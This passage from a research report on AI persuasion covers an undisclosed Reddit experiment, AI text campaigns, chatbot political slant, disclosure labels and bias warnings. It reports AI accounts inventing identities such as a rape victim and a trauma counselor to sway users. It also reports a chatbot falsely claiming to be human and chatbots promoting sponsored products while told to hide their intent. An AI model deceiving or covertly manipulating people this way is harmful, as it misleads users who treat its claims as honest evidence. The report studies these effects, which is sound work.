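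The small difference between personalized and generic replies could easily be due to chance, so knowing who the poster was seems to have added little. The gains from personalization were small in the British experiments too.

A delta is also an ambiguous sign of a changed view. In an example from the abstract, a man who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to someone who had pointed out "factors that I previously ignored". He may have kept most of his opinion. Nobody asked the posters about their views again later. But they had come to the forum to hear the other side, which is closer to Rawls's idea of a competent judge than anything survey participants have to do.

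It is hard to count these changes of mind as good reasoning, because AI accounts invented personal experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. When someone describes what happened to them, a listener reasonably treats it as evidence. These stories were false, so a poster who changed his mind because of one had been deceived, however carefully he weighed it.

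Such claims were common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed an identity in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The researchers also report that two-thirds of the comments either claimed an identity or targeted one, but they defined targeting broadly. They counted mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists, even where the comment did not address the poster as a member of the group.

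### Why the Reddit results remained unpublished

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. In a statement that Retraction Watch quotes, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed it. They said they had checked every comment for harm and pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views.

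The forum's users had asked for arguments but had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they can't trust that they are talking with people. The moderators also objected that the researchers had started to personalize replies without a new ethical review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The moderators added that OpenAI had studied the same question on a copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed to it.

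According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal.

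Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Jaidka and Ahmed report. The officer also announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers then decided not to publish. The university told the trade publication Research Live that they had made this decision "of their own accord" and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly in future (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

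The abstract is therefore the only account of the results that other researchers have been able to examine. The experiment provides some evidence that AI-written arguments can succeed outside a survey, but its estimates of effect size deserve much less confidence than those from the preregistered experiments whose full methods are public.

### Campaigns and influence operations

Some election campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and people who run covert influence operations are said to use it similarly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite three sources from 2026 for this: a July NPR report on political text messages, a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and a September Anthropic report on misuse of its models. They cite these sources to show that such conversations take place, not how many people changed their minds or votes.

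A campaign can use AI without having much effect. Reuters reported in 2024 on covert campaigns that had used language models to write comments and invent personas, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that such campaigns sometimes failed to gain any traction. To reach anyone, an invented persona needs followers, or at least a place in a discussion that people are reading. Platforms can also require proof of identity, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect them to do so more often as AI improves.

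A campaign could measure the effect fairly easily. It could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from a volunteer or no texts, and then survey all three groups without mentioning the texts. Public records in many American states would also show who had voted, though not for whom. Unlike paid studies, such an experiment would show whether the messages have an effect when voters can ignore them as they normally do.

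### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

When someone asks an assistant whether rent control works, the assistant has to choose which studies to mention, which objections to include and what to put first, and those choices can favor one side even though the person didn't ask to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that everyday exchanges with chatbots can shift political views. Potter and colleagues, in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), examined the political leanings of language models and their influence on voters. Yousefi and Madsen (2026) studied how chatbots shape political attitudes when nobody has prompted them to persuade.

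The argument about scarce attention largely does not apply to this kind of influence, because people start these conversations for their own reasons. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, though most of those users were presumably not discussing politics. When two parties each deploy a chatbot, the effects partly cancel out. But if the assistant that most people use leans slightly to one side, it pushes all its users in the same direction, so the effects could add up even if neither the users nor the developer are aware of the leaning.

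DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several studies that found a left-wing slant in what language models write about American politics, and research that found gender and racial biases in models' summaries of political news. A slanted answer does not necessarily change anyone's mind, and it may be accurate, since the evidence on some questions favors one side. To measure the influence of such answers, researchers would have to compare people who asked an assistant with people who looked up the same question elsewhere.

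Chatbots can also do well in that comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Luettgau and colleagues titled *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. If people learn as much from a chatbot as from a search, some shifts in their opinions may be a normal result of learning more.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx have proposed DeliberationBench, which uses deliberative polls as a standard for separating beneficial influence from harmful influence. In a deliberative poll, a group of citizens reads balanced material on a policy, discusses it and questions experts, and researchers compare the group's opinions before and after. They consider a chatbot's influence more defensible if it resembles the influence of deliberation under good conditions. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals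 with six leading models, and the models' influence was substantial.

The standard is closer to the idea of a considered view than a slider is, because it is based on where people end up after hearing both sides. But it can only measure the direction in which a group moves. A chatbot might move people in the same direction as a good discussion would, even if each of them simply took its word without deliberating.

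### AI labels

The evidence suggests that telling people they are talking with a machine does little by itself to protect them from persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2026 article, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. OpenAI's usage policies already require such disclosure, according to Jaidka and Ahmed.

Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation. In their immigration experiment, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. The total effect was 0.36 points, so even at the upper end of the 95% interval, disclosing that it was an AI would have reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by less than a fifth. However, some participants may not have believed the chatbot when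 it claimed to be human, which would have made the two groups more alike.

A label can also disclose the purpose of a conversation. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product after a chatbot promoted it, compared with about 27% in a control version that placed the same products in the chat without promoting them. Marking the products as sponsored and telling participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them reduced the figure only to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced it much more, to 40.7%, apparently because the chatbot could not promote products as forcefully without being noticed.

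Choosing a product is very different from revising a political opinion, and people are used to advertising. In the chatbot transparency experiment described earlier in this report, disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade did make it less persuasive. Disclosure may work better when it comes as a surprise or on subjects where people resent being influenced.

### Warnings of political bias

Warning people that a chatbot favors the opposing party has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (whose main result is described in an earlier section) had ChatGPT try to correct Americans' mistaken beliefs about economic policy, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They warned some participants that the model's training data favored sources close to the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,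 and showed him with a politician from that party.

| Information before the conversation | Average drop in the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Milder warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The photograph and the details about Altman therefore added little to the bare claim of bias. The share of participants who gave up the mistaken belief altogether also fell, from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% after the stronger warning.

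These percentages may understate the warnings' effect. The researchers selected people who held a mistaken belief and measured how far they moved, so part of the 1.20-point drop is probably regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent. If that part were 0.20 points, the conversation would have caused a drop of 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the stronger one. The stronger warning would then have removed 34% of the chatbot's effect instead of 28%.

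DiGiuseppe and Robison also used a language model to compare transcripts of the conversations. Participants who had read the stronger warning typed and argued more instead of disengaging or dismissing what the chatbot wrote. But the warning contained no information about taxes or rent control, and the researchers suspect that these participants were defending their party rather than looking for the truth.

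The stronger warning also made participants less willing to let an AI challenge their political opinions again. Claims of bias could therefore make each conversation less persuasive and make people less likely to start one. Such claims are already common in American politics. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and in 2025 he issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that models reproduce racial and gender bias. Yet most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, so recent experiments may have taken place when the public was unusually trusting of AI.
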